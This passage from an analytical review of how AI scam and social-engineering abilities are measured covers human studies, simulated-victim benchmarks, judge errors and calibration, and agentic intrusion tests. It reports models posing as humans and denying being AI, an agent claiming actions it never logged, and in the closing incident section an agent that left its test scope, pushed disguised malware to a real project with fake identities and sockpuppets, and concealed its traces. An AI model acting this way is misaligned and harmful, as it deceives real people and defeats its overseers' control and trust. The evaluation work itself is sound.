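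Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. The AI was available for much of the day and restarted conversations that had lapsed. Availability is an advantage for a scammer, and it may explain the result better than skill with words. An experiment that limited both partners to the same hours would help separate the effects of availability and skill.

Some of the findings do not depend on the human comparison. An AI system built on models from early 2025 kept up a false identity for a week with all 22 participants. According to Greenberg, only one of them worked out without help that a partner was an AI. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Some participants may also have had suspicions earlier without saying so. Asking everyone before the reveal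 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

About ten people then agreed to install software at the AI's request. Greenberg describes the outcome as agreeing to download the app, and the paper does not explain how the researchers confirmed that anyone had installed it. Participants had good reason to think the app was safe, because it was a genuine app from an official store and the AI asked them to install it while talking about the end of the study. Gressel and colleagues accept that the 46% does not predict how many people would lose money.

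An Anthropic spokesperson told Greenberg that the model is no longer available and that the newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers scams that include a request for money, whereas their AI only made friends. The 97% is evidence about the model's willingness, not its ability. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025.

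### Experiments with voice

A phone call puts more pressure on the target than a text does, because silence is awkward and there is little time to check anything. None of the AI voice experiments below combined a live AI caller, a person speaking as themselves, and a request for access or information.

In a 2024 role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, 240 participants played a secretary and did not know that the callers were AI. The system, ViKing, transcribed the participant's speech, used GPT-4 to write a reply, and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. The researchers estimated that each successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

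Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the private information, 48 neither agreed nor refused, but instead offered to transfer the call, for example, or asked the caller to send an email. The researchers counted these as failed attacks, which is reasonable for a single call. But a real attacker might send the email or phone back, as the Scattered Spider group does. An experiment with one call cannot show how many of the 48 would have disclosed the information after a follow-up.

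Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that more time gives people more chances to notice the deception. Doubts could also make calls longer, because people who have them ask more questions.

The 240 people were a small part of the 1,099 who signed up. Of the others, 781 left without submitting anything. Many of them had probably reserved a place while they worked on other studies, so it would be wrong to count them as having resisted the attack. The researchers rejected 20 participants who let a call go to an answering machine. This makes sense for a study of conversations, but ignoring an unknown caller is also one of the best defences against voice phishing. Counting these 20 as people who disclosed nothing would lower the overall success rate from 52% to 48%.

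An earlier experiment with a human caller shows how much larger this effect can be. *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (Medical Xpress, 2023) reports that researchers sent letters and emails to 644 members of a long-running study of ageing, with an average age of about 86, and a live agent phoned them. The messages were about a possible leak of personal data and claimed to come from a government agency that did not exist. The participants were deceived rather than asked to play a role.

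Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* reports that 68.5% of those contacted ignored the approach, 15.1% engaged but were sceptical, and 16.4% fell for it. Among those who engaged, about 52% fell for it, which is about three times the rate among everyone contacted. A study that recruited only people willing to talk might have reported the higher figure. The 52% in the ViKing experiment is more comparable to that figure than to the 16.4%.

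More recent studies have tested AI voices on a larger scale but without live scam calls. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 US adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts. Because participants were judging a scenario, nobody was trying to deceive them personally, and no caller could respond to their doubts. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for calls in which a relative seemed to be in trouble.

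The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, including how human the voice sounded. Participants were also suspicious of human voices, recognising them as human less than half the time. As with phishing emails, researchers who use only AI callers in a test could mistake this general suspicion for skill at spotting AI.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a narrower test in which participants classified the opening seconds or sentences of scam calls as human or AI. They knew the study's purpose, and the clips stopped before the caller asked for anything. The results can show whether people would recognize an AI caller by its voice, but not whether they would do what it asked.

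Live AI calls to thousands of people are feasible. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,300 US adults discussed politics by phone with AI callers, speaking as themselves rather than playing a role. Whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to its persuasiveness. Trying to change participants' opinions carries less risk for them than asking for a password, but the same equipment could support a test that ends with a harmless request.

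### A better experiment

In a stronger version of the seven-day study, half of the participants would hear about the productivity app from the AI and the puzzle app from the person, and the other half would hear the reverse. The order of the requests would also vary. If the AI still did better across both apps, the choice of app could not be the reason.

Alternatively, each participant could have only one partner. The AI and human partners could then make the same request, and a lively AI could not make a quiet person seem duller by comparison. Dropouts would also be informative. In the paired design, someone who tires of one partner and withdraws leaves both, so the researchers can't tell which one was the reason.

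The drawback of having each participant meet only one partner, either the AI or a person, is that the study needs more participants. Suppose that 35% of people would comply with the AI and 20% with a person, including 10% who would comply with both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 275 people if each met one partner, or about 120 if each met both. If people withdrew as often as they did in the study by Gressel and colleagues, the paired version would have to enrol about 175.

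The human partners should include several people skilled at social engineering. Former fraud investigators and professional penetration testers, who attack organisations with their permission, are better candidates than staff with two days of training. Using several of each would show how much individuals differ. Another group of participants could receive the request from a partner who had made only brief small talk. Without this baseline, researchers cannot tell how many of the ten people who agreed to install the AI's app would have done so for any polite stranger in the study.

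The endpoint should be the same for everyone. The researchers could define success as opening the app within 24 hours of a request made at a set time, and confirm it by using their own app that records only a random code. They should record promises to install the app as a separate outcome. If one partner may ask three times and the other only once, the experiment measures persistence as well as trust.

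The main result should include everyone who enrols. The simplest rule is to count people who withdraw as not having complied, then show how other assumptions would change the result. Researchers should register this rule, the main outcome and the statistical test before the study begins. They should also use the same model versions throughout. Gressel and colleagues switched to a second model during outages, which was a sensible way to keep conversations going, but some participants may have talked to a slightly different partner.

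Researchers also need a plan for participants who ask whether they are talking to an AI. Greenberg reports later tests in which the researchers told newer models to pose as humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 did not admit it when simply asked, but did when told that the deception was unethical. A model that answers honestly may lose the participant's trust at once, and its low score would then reflect its honesty training more than its skill at building a relationship. Recording how often participants ask, and what answer they get, would help show when this has happened.

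A monitor from outside the research team should follow the conversations and have the authority to stop any of them without asking the researchers. In text chats, the monitor can step in before a harmful message reaches the participant. The AI in the seven-day study already waited a few minutes before many replies, which would give a monitor time to read those messages before they were sent. The same rules should apply to human partners, who can also cause harm.

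Stopping a conversation affects the study's results as well as the participant. A monitor may stop some of the chats in which the AI has gained the most influence, so counting every stopped chat as a failure could make the AI look less capable than it is. Researchers should report how many chats the monitor stopped for each type of partner, and calculate the success rate twice, counting those chats first as successes and then as failures.

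The right to delete data creates a similar problem. People who installed the app may feel foolish when they learn the truth, and may be more likely than others to ask for deletion. Participants should keep that right, but the debriefing could let them choose between deleting everything and deleting the conversation while keeping an anonymous record of whether they complied. The paper could then report how many people chose each option.

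## Language models as simulated victims

A live experiment that compares an AI with a person can require hundreds of deceived volunteers and a monitor to follow their conversations. Evaluators can avoid both by using a simulated victim, which is a language model instructed to play the person being deceived. In one test from November 2026, models played both sides of 1,200 scam conversations for about $18. But the results depend heavily on the victim model, and replacing one with another can change the same attackers' success rate by a factor of 20.

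### How a simulation works

To simulate the help-desk call, an evaluator writes instructions for two models. The attacker is the model under test, and its instructions describe who it should pretend to be and what it should obtain. The victim's instructions describe a help-desk worker, how careful she is, and either a secret she should protect or an action she is allowed to take, such as resetting a password. Each model sees only the other's messages. They take turns until the victim gives in or ends the call, or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

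The evaluator also needs a way to decide whether the attack succeeded. A judge model can read the transcript and score it, or software can log an action, such as the victim using a password-reset tool. A logged action leaves less room for interpretation, but someone has to build the tool and tell the victim how it works.

The turn limit can affect the result too. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stopped its dialogues after ten turns. About 30% of the Chinese dialogues and 41% of the English ones ended with the victim neither giving in nor recognising the scam, and some of those attacks might have worked with more turns. *Game of Phones* (2026) allows 50 turns, and in one of its dialogues the victim gave up the last of the targeted personal data at turn 24.

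### Meta's test of Llama 3

Wan and colleagues used this design in 2024 to compare two Llama 3 models with GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 and Mixtral. A language model first generated a profile of each victim's occupation, interests, location and cultural background. The model being tested then tried to build rapport with the victim and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment or revealing details of their company's security. Each of the five models attempted 250 of these cases.

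A judge model scored the attacks from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (excellent at building rapport and persuading). This scale mainly measures the quality of the attempt, so a skilful attack can still score well if the victim resists it. According to Meta's *Spear Phishing*, the documentation for the test, the judge model also plays the victim. If that model is susceptible to certain arguments, they could raise the score twice, once when the victim gives in and again when the judge rates the attack.

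To check the judge's scores, four people rated the five models' conversations on ten of the cases without knowing which model had produced them. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.89. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as high if the judge had scored every conversation one point higher. The raters also read conversations with simulated victims, so their agreement supports the judge's scoring but doesn't show that the victims were realistic, and nobody tested whether a real person would have opened the attachment.

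Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like people and that a well-designed human study would be more accurate. They concluded only that Llama 3 could help scale moderately persuasive spear phishing, about as well as comparable models. All five models are now obsolete, but later tests have kept the basic design.

### What later tests changed

In SE-VSim, a simulation by Kumarage and colleagues, each victim's instructions describe a personality in terms of the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The attacker poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to obtain personal data, financial details or intellectual property. In 450 of the 1,350 conversations, the party talking to the victim has no malicious goal.

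Attacks did especially well against victims who were highly agreeable or highly conscientious. Kumarage and colleagues argue that this is realistic because it matches research on people. But a model told to play an agreeable person has probably learned that agreeable people are supposed to be trusting, so the match may only reflect that stereotype. For conscientiousness, either result would have matched some of the research. The paper's background section cites evidence that people low in conscientiousness are more vulnerable, while its results section cites other evidence that conscientious people follow instructions from apparent authorities.

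Other researchers have set a stricter standard for success. In a sample dialogue from Yuan and colleagues, the attack counts as a success because the victim promises to open an account and make a small deposit, but a real person might promise this and then change their mind. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026) therefore built PhishSim, a simulator in which the victim has to complete an act outside the chat, such as submitting credentials on a malicious site. This covers more of the steps between replying and complying. But a simulated victim has no real account to lose, so the act does not test the caution that people may feel when they reach the login page.

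Money provides a finer measure. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone who has just received $100, and the score reflects how often and how much the second model pays. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) uses a similar idea in a tournament of 280 games between eight models, each of which plays both roles. The attacker's instructions describe a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, which avoids refusals. An arbiter model counts only money that the victim hands over immediately and without conditions. But a fundraiser can get money without deceiving anyone, so the game is a better test of persuasion than of social engineering.

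Each model received one rating for extracting money and another for keeping it, and the two correlated at only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at extracting money and fifth at keeping it, while GPT-5.2 ranked fifth and first. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two abilities are largely separate. They may be right, but with eight models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

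Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) set out to measure models' willingness to scam rather than their ability. Each of ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personas ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), or 73% of the 1,004 in which the seller played its part instead of refusing or warning the buyer.

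Even the 73% is an imperfect measure of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 received payment in only 22% of its conversations, mostly because it agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. In half of those cases, it openly said it was declining the scam. A low score can therefore reflect a model's reluctance even when it never formally refuses.

Using the same model on both sides causes another problem, which Squire acknowledges. Suppose new safety training makes a model warier of fraud as a buyer but doesn't change how it sells. Fewer buyers will pay, so the model will look like a safer seller.

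### How much depends on the victim

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they paired each of eight models with every other model, and with itself, in both roles. The 18,648 dialogues cover ten types of fraud in English and Chinese. The victims' instructions described an ordinary person with no particular personality, so differences between victims came mainly from the models themselves. The attackers succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones, but these averages conceal large differences between victims:

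| Model playing the victim | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Grok-4 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.6% | 8.0% |

The range across victims is about as wide as the range across attackers, whose success rates ran from 0.3% to 10.1% in Chinese and from 0.4% to 14.5% in English. An evaluator who tested one attacker against one victim could not tell whether the result reflected the attacker's skill or the victim's gullibility.

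Refusals also distort these figures. About 28% of the Chinese dialogues and 21% of the English ones ended in errors, mostly because a model's safety training interrupted the role-play. Grok-4's success rate as an attacker was 3.8% in Chinese and 8.5% in English, but half of its Chinese dialogues ended in errors. Among the dialogues without errors, the rates were much closer, at 7.7% and 9.7%. Yuan and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to play the scammer, so the study did not measure those models' ability.

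The victim's written instructions can matter as much as the model. In Squire's test, the guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller played its role, while the other three personas paid in 87% to 92%. The cautious buyer had the highest rate. Its instructions list paying in two instalments as reassuring, and the seller's instructions suggest offering two instalments, so a high rate was close to guaranteed. The guarded buyer is instructed to look for a sign that the seller is a person who can be traced. Kimi K3, playing the seller, gave 16 guarded buyers an invented phone number, and all 16 paid. A victim with such explicit conditions is close to a scripted target, whose responses the evaluator fixes in advance.

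Other tests target AI agents that handle a user's payments, messages and passwords, because a scammer might try to deceive the agent instead of the user. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) reports a benchmark of 320 tasks that test such agents in simulated apps, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 played the attacker in every task. An attack counted as successful if the software's logs showed an unauthorised transfer or a leak of sensitive information.

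In the Chinese tasks, the attack success rate was 16.9% against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The same attacker could therefore appear weak or strong depending on the target. The ranking of targets by how easily they were deceived also changed with the language. Gemini 3.1 was far easier to deceive than GPT-5.4 in Chinese (52.5% versus 18.1%) but slightly harder in English (38.8% versus 43.1%). Adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4 reduced the attack success rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%.

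A target can also resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate set of harmless tasks. *MULTIMODAL-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when attackers could use forged images, documents and websites. Across 608 tasks, Claude Opus 5 was the hardest of seven models to deceive, with attacks succeeding 7.1% of the time, but it refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. Evaluators therefore need to include genuine requests as well as fraudulent ones, as in phishing studies with informed participants.

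In tests of whether scammers can deceive AI agents, the model does not need to resemble a person because it is the real target, though the apps still have to be realistic. The resemblance does matter if someone uses these success rates to estimate how well GPT-5.4 would deceive people.

### Errors by the judge

A simulation can also produce a misleading score if the judge mislabels the outcome. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, simulated 3,201 scam conversations with older victims and labelled the outcomes with an automatic set of rules. They then audited the labels and changed 49.8% of them. The rules had counted victims as complying when they said they did not have their credit card to hand, missed victims who had clearly committed to paying, and treated any mention of the word "scam" as detection. The researchers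 produced the corrected labels with an improved set of rules and checked only 28 of those labels by hand.

Judge models seem to do much better than keyword rules. Kumarage and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o-mini rate the success of all 900 malicious conversations, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.80. A manual check of 10% of the dialogues in *Game of Phones* found that the software was 94% accurate at identifying disclosed personal data. Sakhawat and Sadab found no mistakes by their arbiter in 45 games, although it could still make mistakes in as many as about 6% of games.

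Accuracy at this level can still be too low when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also mistakes 5% of failures for successes. The measured rate is then:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or about 9%

The judge is right about 95% of the time, yet it nearly doubles the success rate, and half of the successes it reports are false. If the evaluator knows both error rates from a sample labelled by people, they can recover the true rate:

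(0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The sample should include conversations from every attacker, because the judge's error rates may differ between attackers. If one attacker tends to end conversations on a friendly note, for example, the judge may mistake more of its failures for successes. Correcting scores with the average error rates would then leave that attacker's score too high.

Relying on logged actions avoids much of this trouble. In SEA's Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it. A judge that read only the conversation might believe a similar claim about a bank transfer, even though the logs would show that no money had moved.

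### Whether simulated victims behave like people

Evaluators can hold a simulated victim to three standards. The first is that it gives in as often as people do. The second is that attackers rank in the same order of success against it as against people, even if it gives in too often or too rarely overall. The third is that it converses like a real target, with similar questions, doubts and delays. A victim can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and the evidence for each is different.

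There is almost no evidence that simulated victims match human compliance rates. Wan and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Squire all warn readers not to treat their results as human rates, and none tried the same attacks on people. Success rates in these simulations range from about 4% to 73%. Human results also vary widely. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 5.4% of university employees entered data after receiving GPT-4's emails, while in another study 46% of volunteers agreed to install an app after a week of chatting. With ranges this wide, a simulation could easily match some human study by coincidence. An evaluator could also rewrite the persona until the rates agreed, but the match might not hold for the next attack.

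Ranking attackers is less demanding and would be enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. The closest evidence comes from social science. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that give language models the same experiments as people. In the largest, which covered 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. They also tended to exaggerate effect sizes. Tests using simulated victims with the same faults could usually identify the better of two very different attackers, but they might also show a clear winner when people would respond equally to both.

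In Yuan and colleagues' data, the eight attackers ranked in nearly the same order in Chinese and English, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The simulation is therefore consistent across the two languages, but an attacker could rank highly in both by exploiting a quirk that language models share, without being especially good at deceiving people.

A proper check would run the same attackers against simulated victims and real people, then compare how the attackers rank in each group. With eight attackers, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 to meet the usual threshold for significance. The study would need about 1,100 volunteers if each attacker met as many people as in the larger version of the improved live experiment described earlier.

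Simulated victims have already shown some quirks. In Squire's test, Meta's Muse Spark sometimes stepped out of the seller's role to warn the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, Muse Spark in the buyer's role interpreted these warnings as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model by slipping instructions into the text it reads. People also ignore warnings about fraud, but not for this reason. In a few cases the seller resumed the scam after its warning, and some of those buyers paid.

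The evidence that simulations reproduce human conversation is more direct but still limited. *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) compared 3,200 simulated phone scams with transcripts of 338 real calls totalling 179 hours, on features such as reply length, repetition and number of turns. GPT-4's replies were closest in length to those of the human targets.

This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the software limited the models' replies to 30 words and the people's replies were typically 15 to 30 words long. The people on those calls were also scam-baiters, who pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that scam-baiters are not typical victims. The simulated victims had a similar goal, to keep the scammer talking while revealing as little as possible. The comparison is therefore useful for building automated scam-baiters,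 but it provides no evidence about how often a person who believed the caller would comply.

Real scammers can be a harder test of a simulated victim's conversation because they have a financial reason to notice a fake. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that uses 37 invented personas to keep scammers talking, each with a consistent job, routine and financial situation. According to the paper, scammers check that a target's identity is consistent before they put in much effort. A persona that passes this check is realistic in conversation, but it may not make decisions about money or passwords as a person would.

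### Correcting a simulation with human data

Researchers can also measure a simulation's error and correct for it. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration and distinguish it from treating a simulation as interchangeable with people because it has matched them in a related setting. One form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) attributes to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues.

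Suppose a model attacks 2,000 simulated victims and 60% comply. The researchers also recruit 100 real people, chosen at random from the population that the personas represent, and 12% of them comply with the same attacker. For each person, the researchers create a simulated twin with the same age, job and other characteristics, and 62% of the twins comply. The simulation is therefore 50 percentage points too high for these people, and the researchers apply the same correction to the full set of personas:

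corrected rate = 60% + (12% − 62%) = 10%

The correction removes the bias, but it adds uncertainty because it depends on only 100 pairs. Assume that every real person who complied had a twin who also complied. Then 12 pairs agree on complying, 38 agree on refusing, and in the other 50 only the twin complies. The difference within a pair is 0 half the time and −1 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of the error due to chance, are:

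corrected estimate: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000 + 0.25 / 99) ≈ 0.051

human data alone: √(0.12 × 0.88 / 99) ≈ 0.033

Adding 2,000 simulated conversations made the estimate less precise. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the 12% estimate from the human data alone.

A refinement of the method fixes this by giving the simulation only as much weight as it deserves:

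weighted estimate = 12% + *w* × (60% − 62%)

A weight of 1 gives the corrected rate of 10%, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on how well the twins' decisions predict the real people's. In this example it is about 0.18, which gives an estimate of 11.6% with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. That is as precise as testing about 109 people without the simulation.

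Adding more personas would barely help. Even an unlimited number would make the 100 people only as informative as about 109. The twins comply so readily that their decisions barely predict who will comply in real life, even though the example assumes the best possible match for these two compliance rates. A better simulation would help much more. If 12% of the twins and personas had complied, including the twins of ten of the 12 real compliers, the 100 people would have been as informative as about 267.

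*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economics, similarly concludes that simulated subjects can amplify human data but cannot fully replace it. Here they amplify it only slightly, and the researchers still have to deceive 100 people and meet the ethical conditions for that. The main benefit is finding out that the simulated rate of 60% was badly wrong.

The correction also applies only to the attacker that the researchers tested on people. They would need to test several attackers on people to learn whether the simulation overstates each one's success by the same amount. If it overstated every attacker's success by 50 points, for example, comparisons between attackers would still be accurate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends stopping if the bias in a simulated effect is at least as large as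 the effect of interest, because no number of simulated responses will help.

### The case for simulated victims

Simulated victims are still useful for comparing models quickly. An evaluator can run a new model and its predecessor against the same victims, with the same profiles and turn limit, on the day the new model is ready. With 250 conversations per model, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to about 31%. With 2,000 per model, it has the same chance of detecting a rise to just under 24%. Few human experiments with live conversations could detect such a small change.

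A large rise in success against a simulated victim is a good reason to begin a human study, but the absence of a rise is weaker evidence of safety, because the victim may be too easy or too hard to deceive to reveal an improvement. Squire's credulous buyer already paid in 89% of the conversations that the seller played, so a better seller could raise that rate by at most 11 percentage points. Using several victims with different levels of wariness would reduce this problem.

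The victims should also stay the same from year to year. If a company always used its latest model as the victim, the attacker and the victim could improve together and the score might never change. An open-weight model is a good choice because the evaluator can keep a copy, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. The judge should be a different model from both the attacker and the victim.

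Simulated victims let evaluators test cruel deceptions, such as a fake kidnapping or a month of feigned courtship, without asking an ethics board to approve exposing people to them. Some risk remains if the attack material is useful to criminals, which is why Yuan and colleagues did not release their full set of dialogues. Squire published every prompt, arguing that the scam is already well known and that others could not reproduce the results without the prompts. Publication can also weaken a test because later models may learn to recognise it, so Squire recommends keeping some versions private.

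Evaluators should also avoid using the same simulated victims to improve an attack and to score it. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes a system that evolves phishing messages over many rounds by testing them on simulated targets. This kind of process can elicit the attacking model's best performance, but it also favours messages that exploit the quirks of one victim model. Scoring the final attack on victims not used to develop it would show whether it works more generally.

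## Multi-step intrusion tasks with scripted targets, and how to contain them

A test with a simulated victim covers only the conversation, but the help-desk caller also had to learn whom to impersonate and what a reset required, and then log in. In a multi-step intrusion task, the model does all of this work. It acts as an agent, using software tools to move between simulated mail, social and company accounts until it reaches a goal or runs out of time. The people it meets are usually scripted targets, and evaluators often program them to always comply.

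An early study of this kind, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), gave agents tasks such as taking over a bank account and transferring the money out. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. The bank transfer took 26 actions.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an operation required 26 actions and each succeeded independently 95% of the time, the whole operation would succeed about 26% of the time (0.95²⁶). At 99% per action, it would succeed about 77% of the time. Agents can often retry a failed action, so real results will not follow this formula exactly, but a modest improvement in reliability can still look like a sudden new ability.

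A single success rate also doesn't show why attempts failed. In the 2024 study, speech transcription errors caused most failures for many of the scams, while the bank transfer scam also failed because of errors in navigating a complex website. A newer model could fix both problems without becoming better at deceiving people. Evaluators can locate such failures by dividing the task into milestones, intermediate results that software can check.

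### A badge reset in six milestones

Suppose the model's goal is to get a replacement for an employee's door badge at a fictional company. The test network contains the company's website, a social network, a mail server, a help-desk ticket system and a simulated door. The evaluator places three facts about the employee on different pages, such as her employee number and her manager's name, and generates new values for every run so the model cannot guess them. The scripted help desk asks for any missing fact and issues a replacement code once it has all three.

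| Milestone | What the model has to do | Rule for verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find the three facts | Web logs show that it opened every page holding one |
| Identity | Create an account to write from | The account database lists the account, and the model later uses it |
| Contact | Send a request to the help desk | The ticket system holds a request from that account about this employee's badge |
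| Answers | Supply the three facts | The ticket contains all three correct values |
| Reset | Obtain a replacement code | The log shows that the help-desk script issued the code |
| Use | Open the simulated door | The door log records that code before it expires |

Every rule relies on records that the model cannot edit, because agents sometimes report actions they never took. The rule for the reset also excludes cases where the model breaks into the badge system and creates its own code to open the door. This is hacking and worth recording, but it doesn't count as social engineering because the model deceives no one.

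Suppose that in 50 runs the model contacts the help desk 45 times, supplies all three facts 20 times and opens the door 18 times. The success rate is 36%, and the milestones show that most of the failures came from poor research. Averaging the milestones would be misleading, because a model that always completes the first five but never opens the door would score 83%.

The 36% does not predict how often the model would succeed against a real help desk. A real worker might accept two facts out of three, or refuse a caller who has all three because something sounds wrong. The script removes that judgment, which makes the result repeatable but leaves out most of the social interaction, so measuring persuasion requires a target that can resist it.

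### Romance scams against targets who always agree

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), a preprint dated 3 December 2026, applies this design to romance scams. Its main question is whether AI agents would be cheaper for criminals than the people who work in scam centres. The agents operated in a synthetic environment that connected dating, social-networking and webmail services.

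EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran 19 models ten times each. A run counted as complete if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Agents did this in 21 of the 190 runs (11.1%), always with an open-source model. Human reviewers checked the software's judgments about which tasks the agents had completed.

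The researchers programmed the synthetic profiles to comply, so an agent never had to overcome any doubts. The test therefore isolates the ability to run the operation: finding a profile, moving the conversation to another service, keeping track of the story and sending the right email. It doesn't measure whether a real person would have stayed in the conversation or paid. The run also ended with the request for money, so even the compliant target never sent any.

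The 11.1% average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Each model had ten runs, so the 21 successes came from at least three models. Adding more very small models would have lowered the average without making the capable ones safer. Ten runs per model is also a small sample. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

None of the closed models reached the request, and Francis and colleagues conclude that the safety features of frontier models are robust to such scams. But this result reflects the models' willingness under one setup, since the researchers did not try to bypass refusals or adapt the prompts and tools to each model, according to EconoTimes. If the closed models stopped early because they refused, their zeros are no evidence that they lack the ability, and their strength at other long tasks suggests that they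 have it. To test for ability, an evaluator could run versions without the usual safety training, or at least report how many runs ended in a refusal, an error or the time limit.

Francis and colleagues attribute the very small models' failures to a lack of capability, which is plausible for a task with so many steps. But giving every model the same setup can also put weak ones at a disadvantage, and some of these models might have got further with simpler tools.

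The cost estimates also depend on the compliant targets. Successful runs averaged about $0.20 in model use, and all runs averaged about $0.30. If only one real target in 100 paid, an attacker spending $0.30 on each would spend $30 per paying victim, not counting longer conversations and banned accounts. That is still little compared with the cost of weeks of human labour, so the paper's estimate that agents could cut scammers' operating costs by more than 90% may hold for less compliant targets. Francis and colleagues list such targets as a possible next step, along with longer interactions, account bans and teams of people and AI.

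### The July 2026 incident

The simulated dating profiles could not be harmed, but in July 2026, agents in a different test used social engineering on real people without being asked to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the scope of the test in ten of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

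AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none broke out, but there was no comparable barrier between the agents and the public.

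The main boundary was the prompt. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt listed the networks in and out of scope but included no rules on how agents could use the public internet and no ban on social engineering. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a configuration error also marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, which left agents with no permitted solution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

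The most serious case was a Mythos 5 run that lasted more than 30 hours. The agent found no way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names from the fictional setting. One real developer had a project with a matching keyword in its name, and another's email address shared a term with the test network's records. The agent treated both as part of the exercise.

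It then submitted malicious code to the project, disguised as a bug fix. To get the change approved, it researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented identities and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent rewrote parts of its earlier activity to look harmless. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report summarizing the agent's reasoning at this stage. The agent planned to delay its second account's supporting comment by a few minutes so that it would not look coordinated.

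The maintainer refused the code. The user who had been suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated container, where the agent briefly gained control but found no credentials. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

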